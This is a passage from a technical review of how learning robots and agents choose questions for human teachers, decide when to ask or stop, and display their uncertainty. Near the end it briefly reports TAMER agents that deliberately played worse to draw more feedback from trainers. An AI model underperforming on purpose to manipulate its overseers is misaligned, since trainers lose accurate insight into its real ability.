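These methods keep a belief over a modest number of weights. An agent that models reward with a neural network usually uses an ensemble of networks instead, and asks about clips on which they disagree. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing questions by the model's uncertainty alone wastes some of them.

The clips may show behaviour the agent has abandoned. If a simulated walking robot no longer falls over in its first second, it will not walk any better after learning exactly how bad an early fall is. DUO therefore favours trajectories, old or new, that the current policy is likely to produce.

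The person may also be unsure which option they prefer. Some earlier methods ask about pairs for which the average predicted chance is near 50%, even if every network predicts that the person is close to indifferent. DUO instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, which in the previous section's example is 0.8 for the networks that disagree and 0 for those that agree. It also discards any pair for which every network predicts the same winner.

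In earlier tests with scripted teachers, asking about pairs with a predicted preference near 50% worked about as well as asking about pairs on which the networks disagreed. Feng and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because comparing nearly equal options puts a heavy burden on a real teacher. Tests with a scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true reward cannot measure this burden, because such a teacher answers close questions as easily as any others.

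These agents usually ask several questions between rounds of training, and the questions they are most uncertain about may all be alike. DUO groups these questions by how the predicted rewards of the two clips differ from moment to moment, and asks one from each group.

Given the same number of questions, DUO beat five other methods on most of seven simulated walking and manipulation tasks. QPA, which also favours recent behaviour, did slightly better on one running task and in some tests where the scripted teacher made random mistakes. Removing any of DUO's three filters made it worse. In the only test with a human teacher, one person already familiar with the task tried to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. After 150 questions, the DUO agent did this in all ten trials, while an agent using the older method PEBBLE hardly stood up. The result is encouraging, but a test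 with one person cannot establish how much the method helps in general.

### Batches and computing time

Choosing a question carefully can keep the person waiting. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that generating a question by searching over all possible trajectories took 36 seconds in a simple driving task and 146 seconds for a simulated swimmer. For the Fetch robot arm, the search did not finish in a reasonable time. Participants in an earlier study had complained about the speed.

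If the robot chooses ten questions at once, it updates its belief only once per batch, and several people with similar preferences can answer in parallel. But it must choose all ten without knowing any of the answers. Taking the ten with the highest information gain tends to produce near-duplicates. In the coffee example, two copies of the question comparing (2, 0) with (0, 2) together provide 0.520 bits, not 0.630, because the second adds only 0.205 after the first, and even that assumes the person judges afresh each time.

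Checking every possible batch is hopeless, since there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose 10 questions from 200. Biyik and colleagues tried several shortcuts. One finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left. Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, the score for a batch of two questions is

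score = (gain of first)² × (gain of second)² × (1 − similarity²)

Similarity is 1 if the two questions involve the same feature differences and approaches 0 as those differences move apart. Two questions worth 0.3 bits each, with a similarity of 0.9, have a score of about 0.0015. Replacing one with a question worth 0.2 bits, but with a similarity of 0.1, raises the score to about 0.0036. For larger batches, the robot adds questions one at a time, picking whichever raises the score most.

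This method learned fastest in four of five simulated tasks, and repeatedly dropping the weaker of two similar questions was best in the fifth. Choosing the ten questions with the highest information gain came last overall. With batches of ten, each question took about three seconds to produce, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for the slower method. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair, because the batch methods picked from 500,000 ready-made pairs of paths while the slower method built its own. In two of the tasks, the slower method also produced worse questions because its search for paths failed.

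When a robot asks questions in batches, it learns less from each answer, and the loss grows with the size of the batch. The researchers suggest starting with small batches, when each answer changes the robot's belief a lot, and making them larger later. Ten people also taught the driving and ball-tossing tasks by answering questions in batches of ten, chosen using volume removal. The driving looked sensible after about 70 questions and the tossing after about 100, which is more than most people would answer for a household robot.

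### Building better options

A selection rule can only choose among the paths it has. If the laptop and the person are at opposite ends of a long table, the cup can stay well clear of both, so no sensible pair of paths will show which one matters more. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had the robot design the scene as well as the paths. For example, the robot could ask about an imagined scene with the laptop right next to the person.

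For a given scene, CRED draws many sets of weights from its belief, keeps a varied selection of them, and plans the best path for each. Each path is counterfactual, meaning it is what the robot would do if those were the person's true weights. CRED then computes the information gain of every pair of paths. It searches over scenes with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which scene to try next. The person sees the pair with the highest information gain across all the scenes tried.

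The researchers compared CRED with two alternatives in a study with 25 people. The first alternative picked the most informative pair from random paths in randomly altered scenes. The second planned both paths for the average of its belief about what the person wanted, with some random variation, so the paths tended to reflect the same guess. Each participant answered six questions per task. In the tabletop task, the robot had to keep a cup of coffee away from electronics, and in the navigation task, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The table gives median results. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one, and workload is the effort people reported on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire.

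| | CRED | Random paths and scenes | Average-belief paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead over random paths in tabletop accuracy. Reaching 0.97 with six answers is impressive, since they can carry at most six bits. However, the researchers told participants what to prefer so that they could measure the results against a right answer. People who are still working out what they want may answer less consistently, and they may find an imagined scene harder to judge than their own table.

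Random paths in random scenes were competitive with CRED in the simulated navigation task. Those paths did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features. The real participants found them harder to compare than sensible paths, a difficulty that a simulated person does not have. CRED's weakness is computing time, because it has to plan a set of paths for every scene it considers.

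### Language models, and when random is good enough

Training a language model from preferences requires people to compare many pairs of written answers, so a good rule for selecting pairs could save a lot of money. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compares several rules on a small artificial problem with a known reward. Choosing the pairs with the least predictable outcomes mostly matched options with almost equal rewards, much as random sampling did. Volume removal has the same weakness. Choosing the pairs with the largest predicted difference matched extremes, which explores widely but can provide little information. D-optimal design, a classical method that picks comparisons to estimate all the weights precisely together, balanced the two.

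Near-ties are sometimes worth asking about. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) aims to find the best option for each situation, and gives more comparisons to pairs that are hard to separate. The number of comparisons is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that one option beats the other, so a pair at 50% gets almost three times as many as a pair at 90%. This formula is half the volume-removal score, but here p is how often one option actually wins, and only more answers can show whether it is above or below 50%. For a coffee robot with one owner, a near-tie usually means that either path is acceptable.

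*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests another selection method on a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. Reward models trained with this method chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. They improved most over a baseline called selective sampling and less over D-optimal design. Two other reward models judged the choices, so the test shows agreement with those models and not necessarily with people.

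*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method chose prompts where the language model was uncertain, then filtered pairs of answers by the predicted difference in reward. With the same number of comparisons, random selection was hard to beat. This is probably because a modern language model already writes plausible and varied answers, so even a random pair is relevant to what it is learning. Much of DUO's advantage comes from discarding irrelevant pairs, and there are fewer of those here.

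Active selection can also fail to help even when the agent's uncertainty estimates are good. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, a method for keeping a belief over a neural reward model. With active questions, it beat the active versions of all but one rival method. But the researchers found no reliable difference between PreferenceEKF with active questions and PreferenceEKF with random ones. Comparing it only with rival methods would have made the choice of questions look more important than it was.

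## Deciding when to ask and when to stop

Even a well-chosen question interrupts someone. If the coffee robot asks before every trip across the table, it saves its owner little effort, but if it never asks, it will sometimes take a path the owner would have ruled out. Suppose an interruption loses 1 point, a wrong path loses 10, and an answer always settles the matter. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong path is above 1 in 10. If a wrong path could ruin the laptop and lose 100 points, asking is worthwhile above 1 in 100.

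The owner could decide when to step in, but would then have to watch the robot the whole time. Under the rules below, the robot decides instead.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule is to ask whenever an uncertainty score passes a fixed threshold. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to a 2007 system by Chernova and Veloso, in which a robot handed control to a person when its confidence was low. Later researchers mostly changed the score, for instance by measuring how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

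Scores tend to fall as a robot trains, so a threshold that suits the first day may produce hardly any questions on the tenth. A high score also doesn't mean an answer would change what the robot does.

### What an answer is worth

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, instead calculate how much better the robot could do if it knew the answer:

value of a question = expected reward after hearing the answer − expected reward without asking

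In the earlier choice, path A scores 2 for distance from the laptop and 0 for distance from the person, and path B scores the reverse. With equal belief in the three sets of weights, each path has an expected reward of 1.13. Whichever path the person picks, the robot's belief shifts and the expected reward of that path rises to 1.64. Asking therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.51 points, and the robot should ask if the penalty for interrupting the person is smaller than that. In the two-route kitchen, where both remaining sets of weights favoured the same route, another question would add nothing by this formula.

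Myers and colleagues used the rule in a simulated car on a crowded motorway. The car had learned in advance how to drive for many preferences, and had to work out which its passenger held. It asked about its next action. For example, if it was stuck behind a slower car with no room on the left, it could ask whether to slow down or overtake on the right. At each moment it computed the value of every possible question and asked the best one if its value exceeded a threshold.

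In principle, the threshold represents how burdensome an interruption is, but the researchers tuned it until the car asked about as many questions as they wanted. Their method is a good way to allocate a limited number of questions, but designers can't use it to decide what that number should be.

They compared it with a threshold on uncertainty and with asking at random moments. The table shows average results for 22 people. The speed figures cover only those who cared more about speed than about their lane.

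| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty threshold | Random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question at consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The uncertainty rule mostly repeated questions, presumably because its score often stayed above the threshold after an answer. However, the new method's lead over the uncertainty rule was statistically significant on only one of the five ratings people gave, the one for asking at important points. The method also assumes that people answer instantly, which is hard to do in traffic. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead to give people more time.

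### Asking when learning stalls

An agent can also time its questions by its own progress. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) introduce SPARQ in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. SPARQ asks for help if performance has dropped by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps, called the patience. Each question uses part of a fixed budget and starts a cooldown, during which the agent cannot ask again. They suggest setting the patience to the length of one to two typical attempts at the task, and adjusting the cooldown until the agent asks at the rate the budget allows.

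The researchers tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program standing in for the person. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ it always succeeded and used 13.2% of the budget, against 26.6% for an agent that asked at every step, which is the reported saving of about half. But an agent that asked at random moments also always succeeded, and it used 12.6%. Even after the researchers subtracted a penalty for each question, the agent that always asked scored highest (198.4), followed by random asking (196.6) and SPARQ (192.4).

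Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the easy task, in which help is useful at almost any moment. They argue that SPARQ's steadier rate of questions would tire people less. This is plausible, but no people took part in the study. The rule also needs a measure of progress, such as distance to the goal. A coffee robot that does not yet know what its owner wants has no reliable measure, and could get steadily faster along a path the owner dislikes.

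### Adjusting the threshold from failures

Luijkx and colleagues' system, ASkDAgger, keeps the uncertainty threshold but adjusts it as the robot learns. When the robot is unsure, it shows the teacher what it plans to do, and the teacher's answer shows whether the question was necessary. The user sets a target, such as having the robot check with the teacher on 90% of the plans that would otherwise fail. The target can also be a limit on needless questions or a minimum success rate.

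To find the threshold, the robot first corrects older uncertainty scores for the general fall in uncertainty during training. It then uses recent verdicts to fit a curve that predicts the chance of failure from the score. The teacher never judged the plans that the robot carried out without asking, so the robot uses the curve to guess which of those failed. Finally, it picks the threshold that would have caught the target share of failures.

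The robot also asks at random some of the time, however confident it is. Otherwise it would have verdicts only on plans it already doubted. The random checks catch some failures too:

share of failures caught = s + p × (1 − s)

Here s is the share that the threshold catches and p is the chance of a random check. If p is 20% and the target is 90%, the threshold must catch 87.5%. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, with p at 10% and a target of 90%, the system caught 89.9% of failures. Without the guessed verdicts, it caught 62.8%.

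The teacher can approve the robot's plan, demonstrate the right one, or relabel a failed plan with the instruction it would have fulfilled. If the robot was told to fetch the yellow bolt and planned to fetch the red one, its plan is still a correct example of fetching the red one. In an engine-assembly task with a real robot arm, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average, demonstrating one by marking where to pick up and place a bolt took 7.0 seconds, and relabelling took 7.5 seconds. In simulation, relabelling raised the reward on tasks with unfamiliar objects by 62% on average.

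Those seconds are a small part of the total. Once Luijkx and colleagues included the robot's movements and resetting the table, an approval took about 37 seconds and a demonstration about 40. Relabelling added only about 8 seconds because the robot did not carry out the relabelled plan. The timings come from a single 45-minute recording. The researchers leave a study with participants, and teachers who make mistakes, to future work. A teacher who approves bad plans without checking them would make the robot seem more reliable than it is.

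### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a target success rate into a cut-off. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a robot planner built on a language model. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

KnowNo first has a language model write four possible next steps, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo uses the probability the model gives each option's letter as that option's score.

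The cut-off comes from calibration. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios, labelled the right option in each, and computed an error for each one:

error = 1 − probability the model gave to the right option

For a target of 85%, Ren and colleagues sort the errors and take the 341st smallest, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If that error is 0.8, the robot will keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2. The error for a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the right option has at least a 341 in 401 chance of being kept. In practice, they use a slightly stricter cut-off so that they can be 99% confident of meeting the target with the particular examples they collected.

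If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options are kept and the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, it is the only option kept and the robot goes ahead. For tasks with several steps, calibration uses the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, so the 85% applies to the whole task.

The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, KnowNo still met its target for choosing the right plan, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with the original model, PaLM-2L.

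The guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same mix as the calibration examples, and the person to answer correctly. The text given to the model must also describe the objects properly, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The 85% is an average, so the robot could still get one type of request wrong nearly every time. Every failure also counts equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or puts metal in the microwave.

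A guarantee also doesn't make questions rare. Ren and colleagues report 10–24% less human help than with simpler methods, but when a real robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. Their robot samples several possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A model that handles both images and text describes the outcomes and compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement passes the cut-off, the robot performs it, and if several pass, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, a verbal answer won't help, so the robot asks the person to take over and show it what to do. In ambiguous tasks, this method did 30% better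 than earlier methods without calibration.

Other researchers are extending the method. *CoFineLLM* (2025) combines conformal prediction with further training of the language model that does the planning, and *ENCP* (2026) applies it to agents that follow navigation instructions in ordinary language.

### When the teacher is inconsistent

All of these rules can go wrong if the uncertainty comes from the teacher. The coffee robot in the earlier example had no feature for the laptop's lid, so its prediction of the next answer would stay at 50%. If it asked whenever it could not predict the answer, it would never stop asking.

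In *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, Celemin and Kober (2023) estimate the two sources of uncertainty separately. They use disagreement within an ensemble to detect missing data. To detect inconsistency, they train another part of the network to predict where the policy will fail to match the teacher's past feedback. If the teacher has demonstrated both "left" and "right" in the same situation, the policy will fail to match one of them, however long it trains. This second estimate is also high where the policy has not yet learned from clear feedback, so it does not measure inconsistency alone.

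The system asks about both missing data and inconsistency, and asking about inconsistency helped. Fourteen people without a technical background taught an agent to play an Atari skiing game, spending ten minutes with each version. A smiley appeared beside the game when the agent requested feedback.

| When the agent asked | Game score (higher is better) | Pieces of feedback | Mental demand (0 to 100) |
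|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −15,387 | 14,473 | 68.2 |
| Missing data | −10,872 | 13,196 | 58.9 |
| Inconsistency | −8,554 | 12,049 | 44.6 |
| Either | −7,752 | 10,432 | 42.5 |
| Either, with silence as approval | −7,034 | 9,240 | 41.4 |

In the last version, the agent treated silence as approval once it had been asking for longer than people usually take to react (about 1.3 seconds in one model of reaction times). A TAMER agent ignores silence, but this agent has just called for the trainer's attention, so silence is better evidence that the trainer is content.

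The system also learned well from simulated teachers who were wrong 40% of the time. Their mistakes were random, so more feedback made the right action easier to identify. This can take a lot of feedback, though. With two options and a teacher who is right 60% of the time, the majority of 25 answers is right only 85% of the time. A high inconsistency score is a good reason to ask again if the teacher is careless, but not if the teacher is responding to something the robot cannot represent, such as the laptop's lid, and the Delft system cannot distinguish the two cases.

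### When to stop

In theory, the robot should stop asking when the burden of another interruption outweighs the value of the best remaining question. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* reports that Bıyık and colleagues chose questions by information gain and used the same measure to decide when to stop. The designer then has to state the burden of an interruption in bits, which is even harder than stating it in units of reward.

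A robot that looks only one question ahead can also stop asking too early. Suppose the person has picked path A over path B once, and the robot considers repeating the question. If they pick A again, the robot will take A. If they pick B, the two paths tie, so the robot can still take A. Neither answer would improve its choice, so the question's value is zero, even though the answer would be informative. But asking twice more would be worth about 0.11 points, because two answers of "B" would change the robot's choice. Myers and colleagues' rule has this weakness because it values each question as if it were the last.

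Larian and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a robot does not choose its questions but has to judge whether it has received enough feedback. One of their tests uses regret. The robot draws many possible sets of weights from its belief, and for each one computes

normalised regret = (best possible reward − robot's reward) / (best possible reward − reward for acting at random)

If the best behaviour would earn 10, random behaviour 2 and the robot's behaviour 9, the normalised regret is 1/8, or 12.5%. The robot declares the feedback sufficient when regret is below a chosen limit in, say, 95% of the samples. The researchers compared this test with two others, one based on how far the belief had narrowed and one based on whether the robot's behaviour had stopped changing.

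In a small simulated grid world, the regret test was more accurate than the belief test for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Waiting for the robot's belief to narrow wastes the teacher's time if the robot already behaves well. For emergency stops, waiting for stable behaviour was slightly more accurate than the regret test, but both were nearly useless, scoring 0.07 and 0.05 out of 1.

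The regret test relies on the robot's own belief, so it can fail if the teacher is consistently wrong. The inattentive person described earlier, for example, left the robot almost certain of the wrong weights, so it would estimate that it had little left to learn. Occasional random checks like those in ASkDAgger could catch the error if the person pays more attention to an actual plan than they did to the questions. The checks would also help when the owner's preferences change after the robot has stopped asking.

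## Measuring uncertainty, showing it, and what teachers then do

A robot that has stopped asking questions can still show its owner how sure it is. The owner can then decide whether it needs more teaching, without having to answer questions at a bad moment. But the owner has to notice the signal and know how to respond, and experiments with real teachers have had mixed results.

### What the number measures

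One simple measure is how far the current situation is from the ones the person has already taught. Li and colleagues used it in an agent that learned to play Tetris by the TAMER method, from a trainer's approval and disapproval. Before placing each piece, the agent found the three most similar boards on which it had already received feedback, and calculated

uncertainty = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

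Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, d₂ to the next and d₃ to the third. The agent measures distance by comparing two boards on 46 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. It squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 17.5. Once the trainer responds to the current piece, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0, so the three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty drops to 6. The drop is the same whether the trainer pressed the right or wrong button. Li and colleagues call the measure coarse, and chose it because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible.

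Half of the features are squares of the other half, which can distort the distances. The squared heights of columns with 2 and 4 blocks differ by 12, while those of columns with 10 and 12 blocks differ by 44. Unless a designer rescales the features, two tall columns will seem less alike than two short ones that differ by the same number of blocks.

An agent can instead compare the scores of its two best actions. If the coffee robot predicts an approval of 0.62 for one path and 0.60 for another, it has little reason to prefer either. Any agent that scores its actions can compute this gap, but the gap is an ambiguous sign of uncertainty. When it is small, both paths may be fine, and then the robot has nothing to learn. The gap may also be large in a part of the table where nobody has taught the robot, which might predict 0.9 for one path and 0.1 for another only because its formula has to produce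 some number.

An agent that keeps a belief over reward weights can use the spread of that belief. The robot in Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, predicts what the person will do next, and its confidence is the chance it gives to that prediction:

confidence = sum over possible weights of [belief in the weights × chance of the predicted action under those weights]

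With the three sets of weights used earlier, the coffee robot starts by giving path A a chance of 0.5. After the person picks A once, the chance rises to 0.69. But if later answers convinced the robot that the person has the even weights, the chance would return to 0.5, and the robot would look unsure even though it had nothing left to learn. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble avoids this problem.

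The table shows how the coffee robot would look under three of these measures. In every row but the first, the person has already taught the robot a lot.

| Situation | Distance from taught situations | Gap between the two best actions | Disagreement within an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has taught it in this part of the table | Unsure | Could be either | Usually unsure |
| Two paths suit the person equally well | Sure | Unsure | Sure |
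| The person's answers conflict | Sure | Unsure | Sure |
| The person has consistently taught the wrong thing | Sure | Sure | Sure |

Showing any of these numbers cannot warn an owner whose teaching is consistently mistaken. The owner could still notice the mistake if the robot also showed what it was about to do.

### Ways of showing it

Habibian and colleagues review the channels a robot can use to communicate what it has learned. The channels differ in how much detail they can carry and how much attention they take from the task.

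| Channel | What it can convey | How it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, graphs or pictures on a screen | Almost anything, but only in two dimensions | The person has to look away from the robot |
| Augmented-reality headset | Planned paths and doubtful points, drawn where they belong | Little looking away, but the person has to wear it |
| Projections, or lights on the robot | A direction, or a need for help | Little, and the person can miss it |
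| Gaze and gesture | The object or place the robot is considering | Little, but people can misread it |
| Beeps and tones | An alert, or a level shown by pitch | Reaches people wherever they are looking |
| Speech | Reasons and specific doubts | Takes time to listen to |
| Touch | An alert, or the part of the robot in doubt | Hard to miss while the person is in contact |

Screens are cheap and familiar, but a flat picture can hide an error in depth. Habibian and colleagues describe an experiment by Diehl and colleagues in which people spotted faulty robot motions equally well on a screen and in augmented reality, though they preferred augmented reality. Speech can carry the most specific message, but a longer explanation isn't always better. Struckmeier and colleagues found that people identified errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short, focused explanations than after long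 ones.

Touch can show where the robot is uncertain as well as when. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues wrapped inflatable displays around several joints of a robot arm. If the robot was unsure how to move one joint, the display there inflated, and the person guiding the arm by hand could feel it. Mullen and colleagues combined a wristband that vibrated whenever the robot was unsure of its next action with an augmented-reality headset that showed what the robot had learned. The two together worked better than either alone. Habibian and colleagues suggest a general reason: visual displays suit continuous information, such as a planned path, while alerts suit occasional events, such as the robot becoming unsure. But extra channels can confuse people and sometimes lower their trust.

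*Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* reports that a trainee robot's behaviour, including its pauses, affects how confident and eager to learn it seems. A robot that pauses only to compute its next move may therefore signal doubt by accident.

Habibian and colleagues also ran their own comparison. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair, stopping it when it went wrong and moving it by hand to the right point. In one condition, they could only watch the arm. In another, a screen beside the arm showed a sphere at each point it was heading for, coloured green if the robot was confident and red if it was not. In the third, a headset drew the points over the real workspace, and an inflatable band squeezed the person's wrist when the arm approached a point the robot was unsure about. The robot counted as unsure when its ensemble of networks gave predictions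 of the next point with a standard deviation above 0.45.

With either display, people always knew which chair leg the arm was going for. Without one, they misread it 35% of the time and taught a part of the task that the arm was not attempting. The arm also learned to place the legs more accurately with the displays, and did best with the headset and wristband. People still gave the screen the highest preference score. Several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, while one complained that the screen made them look away from the robot.

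Both displays showed the robot's next move together with its confidence, so the study cannot separate the effect of showing the move from the effect of showing confidence. People must have become better at reading the arm's target mostly because they saw the next move, since a red or green light alone would not have shown which leg the arm was reaching for.

### The Tetris experiment

The Tetris experiment tested an uncertainty display on its own. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) first reported it, and Li and colleagues published a longer analysis in 2015. The researchers recruited 70 people online from more than ten countries and dropped 19 who never started or who trained several agents by mistake, which left 51.

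Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Nineteen also saw a graph above the board with a bar for each piece, showing the agent's uncertainty under the formula above. Its axis was labeled only "high" and "low" so that trainers would look at changes rather than absolute values. The other 16 saw a similar graph with a bar for each game, showing how many lines the agent had cleared. The instructions explained the graphs, and everyone could train their agent as often as they liked for seven days. The researchers then had each agent play 20 games without its trainer.

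| | No graph | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Feedback, compared with no graph | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Pieces placed in training, compared with no graph | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Final score (lines per game) | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |
| p-value for the difference in score | – | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The 2013 paper words the increases as "390% more" feedback and so on, which would add 1 to each of the ratios, but the pattern is the same. Both graphs drew significantly more feedback, but in different ways. The uncertainty group gave about 1.4 times as much feedback per piece as the control group, and the performance group only about 0.3 times as much. Trainers who saw the score spent much longer with their agents but mostly let them play.

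The differences in final score were not statistically significant. A p-value of 0.24 means that if the uncertainty graph had no effect, a drop at least this large would appear about one time in four. Li and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count differences in only one direction, even though they had predicted that the uncertainty graph would raise the score. Counting differences in both directions would double both p-values to about 0.5.

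The abstract of the 2015 article nevertheless states that performance "increases only in response to the addition of performance-oriented information", which is a stronger claim than the data support. In the experiment, the uncertainty graph drew a lot of extra feedback with no detectable benefit, but the results don't establish whether the graph made the agents worse.

Li and colleagues suspect that trainers worked to shrink the bar instead of improving the agent's play. They liken this to the management saying "you get what you measure". The bar is easy to shrink because, under the formula, any response to an unfamiliar board lowers the uncertainty. As evidence, they report that the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with the stack piled up in the middle, where feedback was unlikely to help, according to the 2013 paper. Within this group, more selective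 trainers had better agents. However, an agent's skill also affects which boards come up, so poor play may have caused some of the wider feedback. Li and colleagues' best reply is that the groups began to differ after about 300 pieces, while the agents were still improving.

The researchers also simulated a distracted trainer by taking the control group's recorded sessions and adding a random approval or disapproval, with probability ε, at each point where a trainer had given no feedback. They did this ten times for each trainer and trained new agents on the results. With ε at 0.25, the average uncertainty and the final score came close to those of the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 pieces, the real group's uncertainty was lower than in the ε = 0.25 simulation and closer to the result for ε = 0.5. Trainers may have pressed the buttons more freely once the agent had stopped improving.

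The simulation shows that random feedback could produce results like these. It is weaker evidence that trainers actually gave random feedback, because the researchers chose the ε that fitted best, and the drop in score it explains may be due to chance. In the 2015 article, trainers in the uncertainty group who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73). People who felt sorry for a struggling agent might well press more buttons, but this correlation may also be due to chance, because it was one of 24 that the researchers tested.

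Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Knox, Glass and colleagues that had a similar outcome. TAMER agents deliberately played worse whenever their trainers' feedback became sparse. This drew more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse. Counting feedback is therefore a poor way to judge a display.

### Showing the next move with gaze

Thomaz and Breazeal tried a less prominent signal in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people teach a virtual robot called Sophie. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, people change how they reward an agent as they better understand how it works, so seeing what it is about to do should help them.

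The site CogSci Summaries describes two of the experiments. In one, some people could guide Sophie before it acted, as well as give feedback. With guidance, Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. The other compared the guided version with one in which Sophie first looked at the object it was about to use, and looked longer when it was less certain.

Later papers differ on the effect of the gaze. Li and colleagues report that people gave less redundant guidance but that Sophie did not learn any better. Huang and colleagues cite the same article for the claim that gaze led to more informative rewards and faster learning. If Li and colleagues are right, the gaze was still useful because it saved the teacher some effort. Guidance alone had already made learning much faster, so there may have been little room for further improvement.

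While a teacher demonstrates a task, the robot only watches, so the teacher can't see what it has learned. Huang and colleagues had the robot predict each demonstration before the teacher finished it. When the teacher picks up an object to put in one of three bins, the robot looks at the bin it predicts the teacher will choose. A wrong guess shows the teacher what to work on. The robot moves at its top speed multiplied by the confidence figure above, so it moves faster when it is more confident.

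They first tested this online with 87 people and a cartoon learner that moved to its predicted bin and stated its guess. Objects lay in two rings. Those in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. People had to teach both rules with as few examples as possible. Each person taught one of three learners, once without the display and once with it:

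- One learner began with no leaning towards any rule. The display made no difference to how well it learned, but teachers judged its knowledge more accurately.
- Another began with a strong leaning towards the nearest bin. With the display, teachers gave it more examples from the outer ring, and it learned better.
- The third had no feature for shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. With the display, teachers gave it more examples and it performed worse, but they got a more accurate idea of what it could do.

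Everyone taught without the display first, so practice could account for some of the improvement, but it cannot easily explain why only one of the three learners improved. The results also match the researchers' simulations of ideal teachers. In those, the display improved learning only when the learner started with a leaning the teacher didn't know about, because a teacher who already knows exactly what the learner believes gains nothing from seeing it.

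Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which the learner always moved at the same speed, so that it showed its guess but not its confidence. This made no significant difference to how well it learned, how many examples people gave, or which ones they chose, so most of the benefit came from showing the guess. However, without the change of speed, teachers tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule.

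Next, 17 students taught a real PR2 robot that began with the strong leaning towards the nearest bin. The robot turned its head towards the bin it predicted, but nobody had told the students what this meant. Nine of them worked it out. The others thought the robot was watching where the object had come from, or was nodding to show it had understood. The nine gave more outer-ring examples once the robot used its gaze, and the robot learned better from them. The other eight showed no such change. Almost nobody noticed that the head moved at different speeds.

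Those nine students sorted themselves into the successful group, so they may simply have been more attentive teachers. Nearly half the students misread the display, which is a serious weakness for a signal that is supposed to be natural. A sentence of explanation beforehand might have prevented most of these misreadings.

### Statements that adapt to the teacher

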